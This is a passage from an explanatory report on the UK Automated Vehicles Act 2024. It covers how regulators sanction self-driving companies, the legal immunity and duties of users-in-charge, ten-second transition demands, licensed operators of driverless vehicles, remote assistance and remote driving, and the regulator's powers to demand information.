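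Many infractions will be minor. FirstGroup, a bus company, pointed out that a car straying into a bus lane could hold up a hundred passengers. The Commissions wanted the regulator to look into these infractions too, partly because they can be an early sign that something is wrong with a vehicle. They expected most infractions to come from missed signs and outdated maps. They doubted that companies would report many themselves, because a car with faulty programming may be unable to detect the fault.

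### What the regulator can do

An infraction does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commissions wanted the regulator to find out from the ASDE how and why the infraction happened before choosing a response. Lightwood told Parliament that ministers may also consider the safety principles when deciding whether to investigate and how severe a sanction should be.

The Act provides for compliance notices, redress notices and monetary penalties. On technical matters, the Commissions thought the regulator should specify the result and let the company choose the method. FiveAI gave the example of a car that hesitates to merge into a lane, a problem that better sensors might solve more safely than new software. Redress could go to people who suffered no injury, such as bus passengers delayed by cars that repeatedly misuse a bus lane.

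Ministers can also act on the authorisation itself. Under section 8, they can vary, suspend or withdraw it without the ASDE's agreement if any of the following is true:

- the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction;
- somebody has failed to meet an authorisation requirement;
- the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test in all its authorised locations and circumstances.

A variation might bar the car from the kind of junction where it ran the light. If ministers only suspect they have grounds to act, they can suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation while they investigate. The company can appeal.

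Read literally, this means that if one car runs one red light, every car of its type could lose its authorisation. That seems inconsistent with the self-driving test, which accepts a low risk of infractions. The Commissions saw withdrawal as a last resort. They thought an incident within the accepted level of risk could still lead to a civil penalty or an order to improve, but should not lead to withdrawal without evidence that such incidents would recur often enough to breach the overall standard. The Act leaves it to ministers to exercise that restraint.

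A good reason to give ministers such a broad power is that a fault in one car's software is probably in thousands of others too. But if ministers use the power, someone who paid for a self-driving feature could lose it overnight. The Commissions thought the safety regulator should leave complaints about this to ordinary consumer law.

### A death without a defendant

The company is not convicted of a driving offence in this process. The police normally obtain a search warrant because they suspect an offence, but once it is clear that the vehicle was driving itself, there is no driving offence to suspect. The Commissions therefore had to recommend separate search powers for the regulator.

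This is harder to accept when a self-driving car kills somebody than when it runs a red light and nobody is hurt. A human who drove the same way might go to prison for causing death by dangerous driving. When the car drives itself, the act is a traffic infraction, the user-in-charge is generally immune, and the ASDE answers to a regulator. The victim's family could reasonably ask why a company faces a compliance notice for driving that would be a crime if a person did it.

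The Commissions preferred regulatory sanctions because criminal cases can be slow, expensive and uncertain. Of the 68 people and organisations who responded to their list of sanctions, 58 supported all of it. The Tempe crash is some evidence for their view. Uber's testing in Arizona stopped within eight days, while the criminal case took more than five years and its only defendant was the woman in the driving seat. A corporate driving offence would also be difficult to design. Without a fault requirement, it would be little more than a fine imposed by a court, but to prove fault, prosecutors would have to find it among hundreds of engineers and managers.

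This is a strong argument about preventing future deaths, but it does less to answer the family's question about the death that has already happened. The Commissions partly recognised this when they recommended *restorative conferences*, at which senior managers would meet an injured person or a bereaved family to discuss why the accident happened and how they would prevent another. In an Australian case they cited, insurance managers felt ashamed after visiting Aboriginal communities that had been mis-sold policies, and the company compensated the policyholders. The Act contains no separate sanction of this kind.

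Who chooses the sanction also matters. Under the Act, the Secretary of State does this as well as authorising the vehicle and enquiring into incidents, although separate agencies may do the work. A prosecutor, by contrast, is independent of the department that allowed the car on the road. Section 39 requires arrangements for deciding whether to take enforcement action, but it doesn't require any action. When the Commissions asked whether authorisation and enforcement should have separate regulators, 29 of 63 respondents said yes and 15 preferred a single body. Some feared that the pressures of approving vehicles would compromise safety. The Commissions left the choice to the government.

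An authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) that misleads the regulator about safety can commit a criminal offence, which is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Corporate manslaughter law still applies, because the Act's immunity protects the person in the driving seat, not the company. But a conviction requires a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part, and this is hard to prove against a large company.

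That leaves the company that tells the regulator the truth about a bad design and gets its authorisation anyway, but whose failings are not serious enough for a manslaughter conviction when its vehicle kills somebody. The Tempe crash might have been such a case if Uber had told a regulator about the one-second delay in its emergency braking. The regulator would then share the blame for accepting the design and would also be the only body left to punish the company.

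## What does the person in the driving seat still answer for?

A company may answer to the regulator for how a self-driving car drives, but someone may still be sitting behind the wheel. The Automated Vehicles Act calls this person the user-in-charge and excuses them from blame for the driving, but they keep most of a driver's other duties, such as those concerning child passengers and roof loads. They lose this protection if they miss a valid demand to take over.

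### Becoming a user-in-charge

In section 46, the UK Parliament set three conditions for being a user-in-charge:

- ministers have authorised the vehicle as self-driving, with a feature approved for use with a user-in-charge;
- the feature is engaged;
- the individual is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it.

A motorist therefore becomes a user-in-charge when they turn the feature on, for example when joining a motorway, and an ordinary driver again when they take back the wheel. This could happen several times in one journey.

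The authorisation specifies when a feature counts as engaged. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted a feature that somebody had switched on to count as engaged even if it had since stopped working. So if the system failed and the car ran out of control down a hill, the user-in-charge would not answer for it.

A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat loses that status because they are no longer in a position to control the car, but section 49 still treats them as the driver until somebody else takes over or the self-driving feature switches off. If nobody else is at the controls, they also commit a new offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills somebody.

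### What the immunity covers

Under section 47, a user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. The immunity covers speeding, running a red light and careless or dangerous driving, even if somebody dies. It also covers penalty charges, such as those for driving in a bus lane. It extends to the car's use of its lights and signals, but not to the person's own fitness and qualifications.

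The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Act justify the immunity on the ground that the authorities have already judged the car able to drive safely and lawfully without a human watching the road. Many driving offences also require no proof of fault, so without the immunity a court could convict someone of speeding because of a decision the software made while they were reading.

Responsibilities can be split within a single incident. The Commissions thought that after a collision the car should do the stopping, because that involves watching the road and braking, while the person should exchange details and report the accident. There are too many traffic offences for the Act to list which ones the person still answers for. Ministers can settle particular cases by regulation, and the courts will have to decide the rest.

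Section 47 also protects a person for a time after they take back control. Suppose the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user-in-charge grabs the wheel. They are now driving in the wrong direction, which is an offence. They are not guilty if the offence results from what the car did earlier and their own driving since taking over has met the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. They would probably lose this protection if they could have stopped safely but drove on to the far end because it was quicker.

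The Commissions first proposed a narrower defence, for cases where a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, objected that this set too high a standard, because acceptable driving covers a range of skill. Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre, pointed out that someone who looks up and sees that a crash is imminent may do their best and still drive worse than someone who was already concentrating. The Commissions then widened the defence, and Parliament adopted it.

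The government's summaries are out of date. Both the *Explanatory Notes* and the Department for Transport's call for evidence still describe the defence as applying when careful and competent driving could not have avoided the offence. A court would apply the wording of the Act, but a motorist who read either summary would think the law is stricter than it is.

### Four exceptions

Section 48 removes the immunity in four situations. The most important is a missed transition demand. The user-in-charge can be liable for offences that happen after the time to take over has run out.

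A user-in-charge who voluntarily leaves the car where it has parked or stopped must also answer for its position, even if the car chose the spot. They need to check for double yellow lines before walking away, as any driver would.

The user-in-charge is also responsible for unpaid tolls and charges, such as London's congestion charge, because the Commissions did not count choosing a route as part of driving. They did count choosing a lane, so the company is responsible if the car strays into a bus lane.

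The remaining exception applies when the feature is engaged outside its authorised locations and circumstances because the user-in-charge deliberately tampered with the car's equipment, or knew that somebody else had. The Commissions gave the example of someone blowing a hairdryer on a temperature sensor to switch on a system designed not to work in freezing weather.

A person who switches the feature on in the wrong conditions, but in good faith, keeps the immunity. Several consultees wanted them to lose it, but the Commissions feared that manufacturers would then write ever longer terms of use to shift responsibility onto their customers. If the terms prohibited use in heavy rain, for example, the user would have to judge whether the rain was heavy or moderate. The Commissions wanted manufacturers to build systems that can't be switched on in conditions they can't handle.

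### Still the driver for other purposes

Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for everything outside the immunity. They must have insurance, make sure children wear seatbelts, secure any load and keep the car roadworthy. The Commissions counted installing safety-critical software updates as part of roadworthiness, but they wanted ministers to be able to move some of these duties to the company as the technology developed.

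The user-in-charge must also have a driving licence and be sober, because they may have to drive at any point. Somebody who has been drinking therefore cannot use this kind of feature to get themselves home. The Commissions thought learners should be able to practise taking back control, provided they had an approved instructor beside them and the car had dual controls.

According to the Department for Transport, a user-in-charge must stay awake and remain in the driving seat. The Act's chapter on users-in-charge doesn't mention sleep, and the Commissions expected ministers to ban it through regulations. The department says that a user-in-charge need not watch the road and will be able to use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone. The built-in screen is allowed because it switches off automatically when the car issues a transition demand. The department has asked whether it should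 relax any of the restrictions and whether users-in-charge need special training.

Parliament created a separate offence for setting off in a dangerous vehicle. Under existing law, driving a car in an obviously dangerous condition can count as dangerous driving. In *R v Crossman*, a driver set off with a badly secured load on his trailer, and the load fell off and killed a pedestrian. The court convicted him of causing death by reckless driving, the forerunner of today's offence of causing death by dangerous driving.

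The Commissions wanted to assure users-in-charge that nobody could prosecute them for dangerous driving while the car drove itself, but they did not want somebody like Crossman to escape with a small fine. The Act therefore adds a new offence to the Road Traffic Act 1988, in section 3C. A user-in-charge commits it if, when the feature was engaged, a competent and careful user would have found it obvious that the vehicle's state made it dangerous to use with the feature on. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Under section 3D, it rises to five years if the vehicle's dangerous state causes serious injury and to life if it causes a death.

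The offence depends on what was obvious when the feature was engaged. If a strap works loose an hour later, the user-in-charge probably does not commit it, but could still be guilty of the lesser offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition.

### The demand to take over

When a vehicle has to be able to issue transition demands, section 7 obliges ministers to write requirements designed to ensure, so far as reasonably practicable, that:

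- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the time allowed, called the transition period, is long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally throughout the period;
- the vehicle alerts the person again when the period ends;
- the vehicle deals safely with the situation if the person has not taken control by then.

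Hearing loss affects about one person in six and does not disqualify anyone from driving a car, so a transition demand that relied on sound alone would exclude many people who can drive today. The Commissions recommended combining sound with a visual signal and a vibration.

The Act does not say how long a person must be given to take over. The Commissions found no reliable evidence for a single figure, since the time people need depends on the road, the person and what they were doing. Some consultees doubted that people could safely take over a moving car without much more than ten seconds' warning, while others wanted shorter periods in emergencies.

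United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires at least ten seconds for the driver to take back control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in that time. The Department for Transport calls ten seconds a "de facto international benchmark", but a newer draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum and leaves each manufacturer to justify its own figure. The department has asked whether Britain should set a minimum. The draft statement of safety principles won't decide this, because the government's consultation on them leaves the handover of control to other parts of the framework.

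A user-in-charge has no duty to take over without a transition demand. Under an international engineering standard, people in some automated cars are expected to notice a burst tyre and pull over. The Commissions thought this unrealistic, because even drivers who are already concentrating tend to panic and brake hard. They also worried that lists of events requiring a person's response would come to be based on what the software could not do, and that companies would use the lists to blame people for the software's failures. A user-in-charge should still react sensibly to a fire inside the car, though putting it out does not count as driving.

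If a police officer signals electronically for a car to stop while it is driving itself, the car can respond by immediately issuing a transition demand and telling the user-in-charge what the officer wants. The user-in-charge must follow the direction once they take control or the transition period ends, whichever comes first.

### Ten seconds on a motorway

Suppose the whole scheme is in force, and a commuter on a motorway is using a self-driving feature with a ten-second transition period. The car is approaching heavy rain, in which the feature is not authorised to drive.

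| Time | What happens | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 08:10:00 | The commuter switches the feature on and becomes a user-in-charge | The commuter, for matters such as insurance, sobriety and the car's condition |
| 08:14:30 | The car does 70 mph where overhead signs set a limit of 50 | The company, to the regulator |
| 08:15:00 | The car issues a valid transition demand | The commuter now has ten seconds to take over, but keeps the immunity |
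| 08:15:04 | The car changes lane and cuts up a motorcyclist | The company, to the regulator |
| 08:15:10 | The period ends with no response, and the car sounds a second alert | The commuter loses the immunity for what happens next |
| 08:15:25 | The car comes to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing, as the regulator has approved | The commuter, who may have committed a motorway offence |

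The expired demand does not make the commuter liable for what the car did at 08:14:30 or 08:15:04, and missing a demand is not in itself an offence. If the car had reached a safe and legal stopping place, the commuter might have committed no offence.

Now suppose the car brakes violently at 08:15:12 and a lorry hits it from behind. If the braking breached the requirement to deal safely with a missed demand, the commuter has immunity for the resulting offence, and the company would have to answer to the regulator.

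Or suppose the commuter responds in time and takes the wheel at 08:15:07, just after the car has moved into a lane closed by a red X. The car's mistake has left the commuter driving in a closed lane. They are protected if they leave the lane as a careful and competent driver reasonably would, but not if they stay in it to overtake the queue.

The company may also have to answer for the controlled stop at 08:15:25. A vehicle can commit a traffic infraction only while its self-driving feature is engaged. If the authorisation treats the feature as engaged until the car stops, the regulator could pursue the company for the stop while prosecutors pursue the commuter. The Commissions would have treated the feature as disengaged once the ten seconds had passed, so stopping in the lane would not have been an infraction and only the commuter would have had to answer for it.

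### Who has to prove what

The prosecution normally has to prove its whole case, but under section 51 anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that the individual was a user-in-charge at the relevant time and that no valid transition demand had expired. If a speed camera caught the car at 08:14:30, the commuter would have to show that the feature was on.

The commuter's burden is lighter when the dispute is about how the car behaved after a missed demand. The commuter needs only enough evidence, such as the lorry's dashcam footage, to raise the possibility that the car breached its safety requirements. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the car did not breach them. This is sensible because a motorist can't reasonably be expected to know the technical conditions of the car's authorisation.

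In both cases, the best evidence will usually be the car's own data. It could show that a clear demand expired, which would count against the commuter, or that the demand came late or the vibration failed, which would count against the company. The company may control access to this data, so the commuter's defence may depend on records held by a party with an interest in the result.

### When the authorisation has gone

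Ministers can suspend a vehicle's authorisation with immediate effect by sending the company a notice. The car then no longer counts as an authorised vehicle under section 46. If ministers issued a notice at 08:12, the commuter would stop being a user-in-charge while on the motorway, and the dashboard might not change.

Section 51 protects people in this position if they could not reasonably be expected to know about the suspension and they used the car in line with its earlier authorisation. The immunity and its exceptions then apply as if the suspension had not happened. The same rule covers authorisations that ministers vary or withdraw. A suspension otherwise leaves the authorisation intact, so the company would still have to answer for the car's driving.

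It is less clear when somebody ought to know. A dashboard message at the start of a journey would probably be enough, but an unread email might not be. Ministers must write requirements that make people less likely to use a car unlawfully without realising it. The Department for Transport has asked how companies should tell users about changes.

### Does a missed demand bring back the scapegoat?

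One could object that the ten-second deadline recreates the moral crumple zone. The car reaches the limit of its abilities, a person who was legitimately watching a film fails to respond, and prosecutors charge that person. To the commuter, this may look a lot like what happened to Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe.

Vasquez had to watch the road for the whole journey, and Uber's system alerted her too late to prevent the crash. By contrast, a user-in-charge only has to notice a signal designed to get their attention, while the car keeps driving safely. If the car demands that they take over in a way that doesn't meet its authorisation requirements, for example by allowing six seconds instead of ten, they keep their immunity. The company also can't rely on the person to prevent a disaster, because the car must deal safely with a missed demand.

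The Commissions saw the person's liability and the car's ability to cope as two safeguards. They argued that the law should impose consequences for a missed demand because a car stopped on a motorway may not be completely safe, however gently it stopped. If users-in-charge knew they could ignore every demand without penalty, some probably would.

But the objection is stronger when the car does what its designers intended. The Commissions were prepared to accept a controlled stop in a live lane, because some motorways have no hard shoulder and human drivers can't always leave the traffic before stopping either. In the timeline, engineers designed the stop, a regulator approved it and the software carried it out, yet the commuter is the one at risk of prosecution.

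It is uncertain how far a court would hold the person liable for what the car does after the deadline. The Commissions thought the person should be criminally liable for all of it, and the *Explanatory Notes* similarly describe the driver as responsible for the outcome of not taking control. But under section 49, a court cannot attribute the car's behaviour to the user-in-charge unless that person actually caused it. A defence lawyer could argue that the software caused the stop. A prosecutor could reply that the commuter caused it by doing nothing for ten seconds. The prosecutor's reading seems more likely, because otherwise the exception for missed demands would have very little effect.

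People who physically can't respond are in a worse position. If the commuter had suffered a stroke at 08:14:59, few people would want a prosecution, but the law's way of excusing such drivers is awkward. In England and Wales, a driver who loses control because of an "external" cause can be acquitted, while one whose body malfunctions may have to plead insanity. A diabetic driver may therefore have an ordinary defence after taking insulin and failing to eat, but only an insanity defence after forgetting the insulin. Scots law has no clear defence for a heart attack at the wheel, although prosecutors there seem to avoid such cases. The Commissions recommended a specific defence for Scotland and wider reform in England and Wales, but the Act's chapter on users-in-charge contains no medical defence.

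The Commissions deliberately made liability depend on what happens after the deadline, so that the penalties would shrink as cars got better at stopping safely. This is a reasonable way to adapt to new technology, but it's hard on the people who use the early cars. Two commuters could miss the same ten-second demand for the same reason, but the one whose better car reaches a lay-by has committed no offence, while the one whose car stops in a live lane faces prosecution.

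## Who answers when nobody is in the driving seat?

For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Automated Vehicles Act requires a licensed operator as well as an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE). A user-in-charge can check the tyres before setting off, take the wheel when the car signals that they must and exchange details after a crash. A driverless delivery van has nobody on board to do these things, and the ASDE, which is responsible for how the van drives, may be a software firm hundreds of miles away.

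### The operator's job

Section 12 defines a *no-user-in-charge journey* as one made by a vehicle with an authorised no-user-in-charge feature, where at some point either that feature is engaged or nobody in the vehicle is controlling it. The definition therefore includes journeys on which somebody drives the vehicle from a control room. It also covers the whole journey, so if a driver takes a lorry from the depot to the motorway, then gets out and lets it drive itself, the no-user-in-charge journey starts at the depot.

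The operator has "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during the journey. As with the ASDE, regulations will set the binding duties, and the operator must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing. Section 13 lets ministers attach conditions to each licence and give some of the work to the traffic commissioners, who already license bus and lorry operators.

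The Department for Transport expects operators to deal with maintenance, passengers, loads, emergencies and situations that the driving system can't handle. An operator might track each vehicle's location, planned journey, occupants and load, and send out support vehicles. Private cars may also need an operator, which might manage breakdowns while the owner remains responsible for insurance and roadworthiness.

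As a rough distinction, *Driverless trucks and vans*, by the law firm Weightmans, describes the ASDE as responsible for the self-driving technology and the operator as responsible for the driverless service. The ASDE is responsible for a vehicle throughout its authorised life, but the operator is responsible only during journeys it oversees. Both are responsible during those journeys, so the regulator can question either about a traffic infraction.

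### A van across a junction

Suppose a driverless van is delivering parcels during rush hour. The traffic lights at a crossroads have failed, and a police officer is waving vehicles through. The van sets off, can't interpret the officer's next gesture and stops across the junction, blocking two buses.

The ASDE answers for the stop, which may be a traffic infraction. The operator has to notice that the van is stuck and get it moving, perhaps by advising it, speaking to the officer or sending a recovery crew. The law firm DAC Beachcroft argued in *Call for Evidence*, its response to the government, that operators must supervise any vehicle that has brought itself to a controlled stop, so that traffic can keep flowing.

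The regulations that will settle the details do not exist yet, but the Act's general division of responsibility suggests the following answers.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it |
| --- | --- |
| The software misread the officer's signal | The ASDE |
| The van asked for help, but the control room took 20 minutes to respond | The operator |
| The operator had no recovery crew within reach | The operator |
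| The van got stuck but sent no alert | The ASDE, and also the operator if it should have noticed that the van had stopped moving |
| Mud covered one of the cameras | The operator if it should have cleaned the camera; the ASDE if the van should have detected the problem and stayed out of the junction |
| The van was out in a storm in which it was not authorised to drive | The operator for sending it; the ASDE if the van should have refused to drive itself |
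| The mobile network failed | The ASDE if the van needed a connection to stop safely; the operator if it had no backup plan |

Where both companies are responsible, each has failed in its own duty, so the regulator can pursue both without deciding whose failure was worse. The regulator still needs to know what happened, and each company will hold records that could incriminate the other. DAC Beachcroft wanted operators to keep logs of sensor faults and of what their remote staff did.

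Under section 57, the police officer at the junction can send the van an electronic direction to move. The van has no user-in-charge to pass the direction to, so it may commit an infraction if it doesn't comply. Section 58 will let police officers and vehicle examiners seize a vehicle that is causing danger or inconvenience with nobody in control, once ministers have made regulations about what happens to seized vehicles. Those regulations may require the owner to pay for the removal, even if the owner is neither the ASDE nor the operator.

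### Driverless without a licence

The Act adds section 34B to the Road Traffic Act 1988. This section makes it an offence to use a vehicle on a road or other public place while it moves under power with nobody controlling it or in a position to do so. Causing or permitting someone else to use a vehicle this way is also an offence. There is no offence if an authorised no-user-in-charge feature is engaged the whole time and a licensed operator oversees the journey. Away from roads, the offence does not apply to machines built mainly for other purposes, such as a robot mower in a public park.

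For this offence, an operator "oversees" a journey if the licensing requirements apply to the operator for that journey, whether or not anybody is paying attention. A licensed company would therefore not commit the offence by leaving its control room empty, though it would probably breach its licensing requirements. If its licence had lapsed, it would commit the offence however diligent it was, unless it had a defence.

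To use the defence, the accused must prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, the facts that made the journey illegal. This should protect a shop that hires a delivery firm with no reason to suspect that the firm's licence has expired.

Operators may need the defence as well. If ministers suspend a vehicle's authorisation with immediate effect, they notify the ASDE, and the self-driving feature no longer counts as authorised under section 34B. An operator with 200 vans on the road could be using all of them illegally before the ASDE has told it about the suspension. The defence would cover the operator until it should have known. After that, it would have to stop using the vans, and section 34B has no exception that would let them drive themselves back to the depot.

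The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 34C raises this to five years if the vehicle causes serious injury and to life if it causes a death. Prosecutors must prove that the vehicle caused the harm during the illegal use, but not that it drove badly. Somebody who knowingly sends out an unauthorised driverless van has avoided every safety check in the scheme, which helps justify heavy penalties for what may look like a licensing offence.

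### Advising the van or driving it

The control room could help the van out of the junction in two ways. In *remote assistance*, somebody might tell the van that the officer is waving it on, and the van would find a safe path itself. In *remote driving*, somebody would steer the van from a distance.

The Law Commission of England and Wales published separate advice on remote driving in February 2023, at the government's request. *Remote Driving* (2023) defines a driver as anyone who steers, brakes, releases a brake or accelerates, or who monitors the vehicle or its surroundings so that they can make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. A person who watches a screen with a finger over an emergency brake is therefore a driver, even if they never press it. This fits the self-driving test, because a van that needs such a person would fail it.

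Several respondents to the Law Commission said it is hard to tell advice from control. Suppose an assistant tells a moving van to make a controlled stop. If the van then changes lane by itself and pulls over at the next opportunity, the Law Commission would not count the assistant as driving. If the van just brakes in its lane, the assistant has in effect pressed the brake pedal and is driving. The same instruction could therefore count as driving in one van but not in another, depending on the software.

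The Department for Transport says that assistance tasks "should not be safety critical" and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Aurora, an American company that makes self-driving lorries, describes a similar rule in a letter published by US Senator Ed Markey's office as part of his inquiry into remote assistance. Aurora's assistants can offer information or advice, but only the driving system decides how to carry out a suggestion safely.

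This is harder than it sounds, because a vehicle sends a request for help when its software can't interpret a situation. In one of the Law Commission's examples, a vehicle stops in front of an unfamiliar object. An assistant identifies it as an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. If the bag is full of bricks, the assistant's mistake could cause a crash. The government's rule works only if the vehicle stays safe when the answer is late or wrong, for example by creeping forward slowly enough to stop again.

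Technology companies and transport engineers gave the government different advice on this. In its response, *Call for Evidence* (2026), the technology trade body techUK says that the vehicle should propose a solution and the human should confirm it. The *Joint AESIN & ITS UK Response to the call for evidence*, from two industry networks for vehicle electronics and transport technology, would limit assistance to the most critical cases, where harm may be imminent. The networks worry that a connection could fail, or that an attacker could interfere with a whole fleet.

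AESIN and ITS UK would thus keep the cases that the government wants to exclude. The government's position seems better, because when harm is imminent, an assistant has the least time to understand the scene and a lost connection would do the most damage. But the concern that AESIN and ITS UK raise about connections is a good reason to make sure that vehicles can cope without help.

### The 2023 advice on remote driving

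A remote driver usually sees the road through video, which makes depth harder to judge, and can't feel ice through the steering wheel. Mobile networks add a delay that can vary from moment to moment. At 20 mph, a van travels about 4.5 metres in half a second. The Law Commission also mentioned the risk that someone sitting safely in an office may start to feel detached, as if they were playing a video game. Developers replied that rested, well-trained and closely monitored professionals could do better than today's drivers. The Law Commission found no clear answer, but thought remote driving might be safe enough in limited circumstances.

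The Law Commission recommended a temporary ban on remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight, unless a safety driver is on board or the organisation has obtained a special order for the vehicle. In the longer term, the operator of a no-user-in-charge journey would be responsible for any remote driving during it. Companies that drive other vehicles remotely, such as a car-rental firm delivering ordinary cars to customers, would need a separate licence. The Law Commission also wanted to ban remote driving from outside Great Britain until countries agree on how to hold the people and companies involved to account.

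Burges Salmon explain that the Law Commission recommended making it an offence to drive a vehicle from beyond line of sight without a licensed organisation overseeing it. The Act contains no such offence. Section 34B doesn't fill the gap, because a vehicle with a remote driver has an individual controlling it. The Law Commission's project page, *Remote driving*, says that the government will decide whether to accept the advice.

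In the meantime, the Department for Transport has asked about three uses of remote driving on no-user-in-charge journeys. A remote driver might move a broken-down vehicle to the side of the road, guide a vehicle past an obstacle it can't handle, or routinely drive a lorry between a depot and the motorway. AESIN and ITS UK would allow remote driving only to bring a vehicle to a safe state so that somebody can recover it. This would cover the van at the junction but not the lorry's regular trips. techUK also expects remote driving to be exceptional, but wants the regulator to judge each case on the company's safety evidence.

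### How many vans per assistant?

The Department for Transport has not proposed a limit on how many vehicles one assistant may support, but it has asked what factors should determine that number. techUK would leave the number, along with training and working hours, to each company's safety case. The Transportation Research Board's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving*, a description of an American research project, says that no standards exist for minimum staffing, response times or the training of remote staff.

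How often vehicles need help matters more than how many there are. Suppose a fleet makes 20 requests an hour, each taking two minutes on average. One assistant would be busy for only 40 minutes of the hour, but if requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for a queue gives an average wait of about four minutes. If the fleet grows until it makes 27 requests an hour, the average wait rises to about 18 minutes. Even this is optimistic, because a power cut that puts out every traffic light in a district could leave dozens of vans asking for help at once.

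To set a sensible limit, a regulator would therefore need to know how often vehicles ask for help. FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* reports that Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all refused to answer. A British regulator could require this information as a condition of the licence. A rule about how quickly an operator must respond would probably work better than a fixed number of vans per person, because it would still make sense as the software improved.

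On training, techUK opposes extra licences and qualifications for assistants, because they are not drivers and the requirements could keep companies out of the market. Its members disagree about whether remote drivers need anything beyond an ordinary driving licence. DAC Beachcroft want professional standards for driverless operations, on subjects such as how the driving system behaves and how to respond to incidents. For driverless lorries, they would also replace the rules on drivers' hours with requirements for managing the workload of remote staff.

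It makes sense for a company to design its own training, since assistants must understand its particular system. Working hours are different because a tired assistant is a risk whatever software the van uses, and a company saves money by employing fewer people for longer shifts. Uber halved the crew of each test car before the Tempe crash so that it could run more cars. This is a good argument for minimum rules set by someone outside the company.

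### Contractors and combined companies

An operator may want to pay other firms to maintain its vans, manage its data or staff its control room. The Department for Transport says the operator would still have the ultimate legal responsibility. techUK accepts this and argues that the regulator should check only whether the operator meets its obligations, not how. That argument is reasonable for cleaning cameras but less convincing for a control room, because a regulator that waits for results may learn that a contractor is understaffed only after an ambulance has been stuck behind a van.

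The contractor may also be abroad. Waymo told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that it has remote assistants in the Philippines, and Senator Markey's office found no other major American company that uses them overseas. The Law Commission's proposed ban would not stop this, because it covers remote driving, not remote assistance. Under section 19, the regulator can require an operator to take reasonable steps to produce a particular worker for interview, wherever that person lives. But a British court would find it hard to punish a worker in the Philippines who refused to attend.

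Some companies will hold both roles because they build the driving system and run the service. The government has promised an integrated scheme for them. If such a company ran the van at the junction, the regulator would have one company to pursue, and that company could not blame a separate operator for the mud on the camera.

However, the public may be less likely to hear about faults if one company fills both roles. A separate operator has good reason to complain when the software keeps stranding its vans, because it has to deal with the consequences. In a combined company, control room staff would be complaining about their own colleagues, and managers could keep the complaint private. An integrated scheme could therefore require only one application but keep the two sets of duties separate, with separate records of what the software did and how the control room staff responded.

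### The people in the control room

The Act creates no separate role for remote assistants or remote drivers. They work for the operator, which holds the licence and answers to the regulator. German law, by contrast, assigns supervision to an individual.

This gives assistants a fair amount of protection. They aren't driving, so the ordinary driving offences generally don't apply to them, and the Law Commission says a driver's criminal liability is much greater. An assistant could still lose their job or, in an extreme case, be charged with an offence such as gross negligence manslaughter. The regulator can also name an assistant in an interview notice. An assistant who refuses to answer without a reasonable excuse, or who gives misleading answers, can face two years in prison. Prosecutors generally can't use the answers against the assistant, except in cases about matters such as false information.

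Remote drivers are much more legally exposed. They have a driver's liabilities but cannot be users-in-charge, because a user-in-charge must be inside the vehicle. They may also take over after the software has failed, with only a video feed to work from. A remote driver who steers the van out of the junction could be prosecuted for a bald tyre they had no way of seeing.

The unclear distinction between advising and driving makes this worse. Suppose an assistant sees a van edging towards a cyclist and tells the van to stop. It brakes in its lane, and a motorcyclist hits it from behind. On the Law Commission's reasoning, the assistant was driving and could be held responsible as a driver. An assistant who did nothing would probably not have faced a driving charge.

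The Law Commission (2023) recommended a defence for remote drivers who work for a licensed organisation. It would apply if a competent and careful driver in the same circumstances would not have known about the problem or would not have avoided the offence. The regulator would then penalise the organisation instead. The Act contains no such defence. Section 50 lets ministers change how existing traffic laws apply to users-in-charge but not to remote drivers, so protecting remote drivers would probably take another Act of Parliament.

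## How are companies made to disclose dangers, and who pays the injured?

A British regulator will struggle to detect software faults by watching self-driving cars from outside. Before the Tempe crash, an observer could not have known that Uber's software waited a full second before responding to an imminent collision. A camera can record a self-driving car running a red light, but only the company can find out whether the software failed to detect the light or miscalculated the distance, and only the company knows how often its cars have nearly hit a cyclist. The government will authorise cars partly on evidence that companies supply, and it expects them to report their cars' infractions afterwards. A company that discovers a fault has a reason to keep quiet, because ministers can withdraw the authorisation of every car of that type.

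The Automated Vehicles Act therefore lets the regulator demand information and makes it a crime to mislead the regulator about safety. People hurt in a crash need some of the same data to show that the car was driving itself when it hit them.

### What the regulator can demand

Regulations under section 14 will set the routine disclosure duties. They can require an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) or a licensed operator to collect information and share it with public authorities, or with private businesses such as insurers. Draft United Nations rules would also require regular reports to the Vehicle Certification Agency on how the cars perform in use.

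When routine reports aren't enough, the regulator can send an *information notice*, which requires a company to provide particular information by a deadline. The company may have to put the information into a new form. For example, the regulator could ask for a list of every time in the past year that a car braked hard for a pedestrian, even if the company held only raw logs. The regulator can also send an *interview notice* to question current or former workers, including those outside the control room. A company that gives up its role must still respond to notices about the period when it held that role.

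Ignoring a notice is an offence, and a court can order the company to comply. If that looks too slow or unlikely to work, a magistrate can grant a warrant to search premises the company uses. Officers can examine anything they can access through the computers there, which should let them read files stored on a server in another country. A warrant is much less useful against a company with no premises in Britain. The Department for Transport also expects encryption and proprietary software to cause difficulties.

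All these powers work best when the regulator already suspects something and knows what to ask for.

### False information and silence

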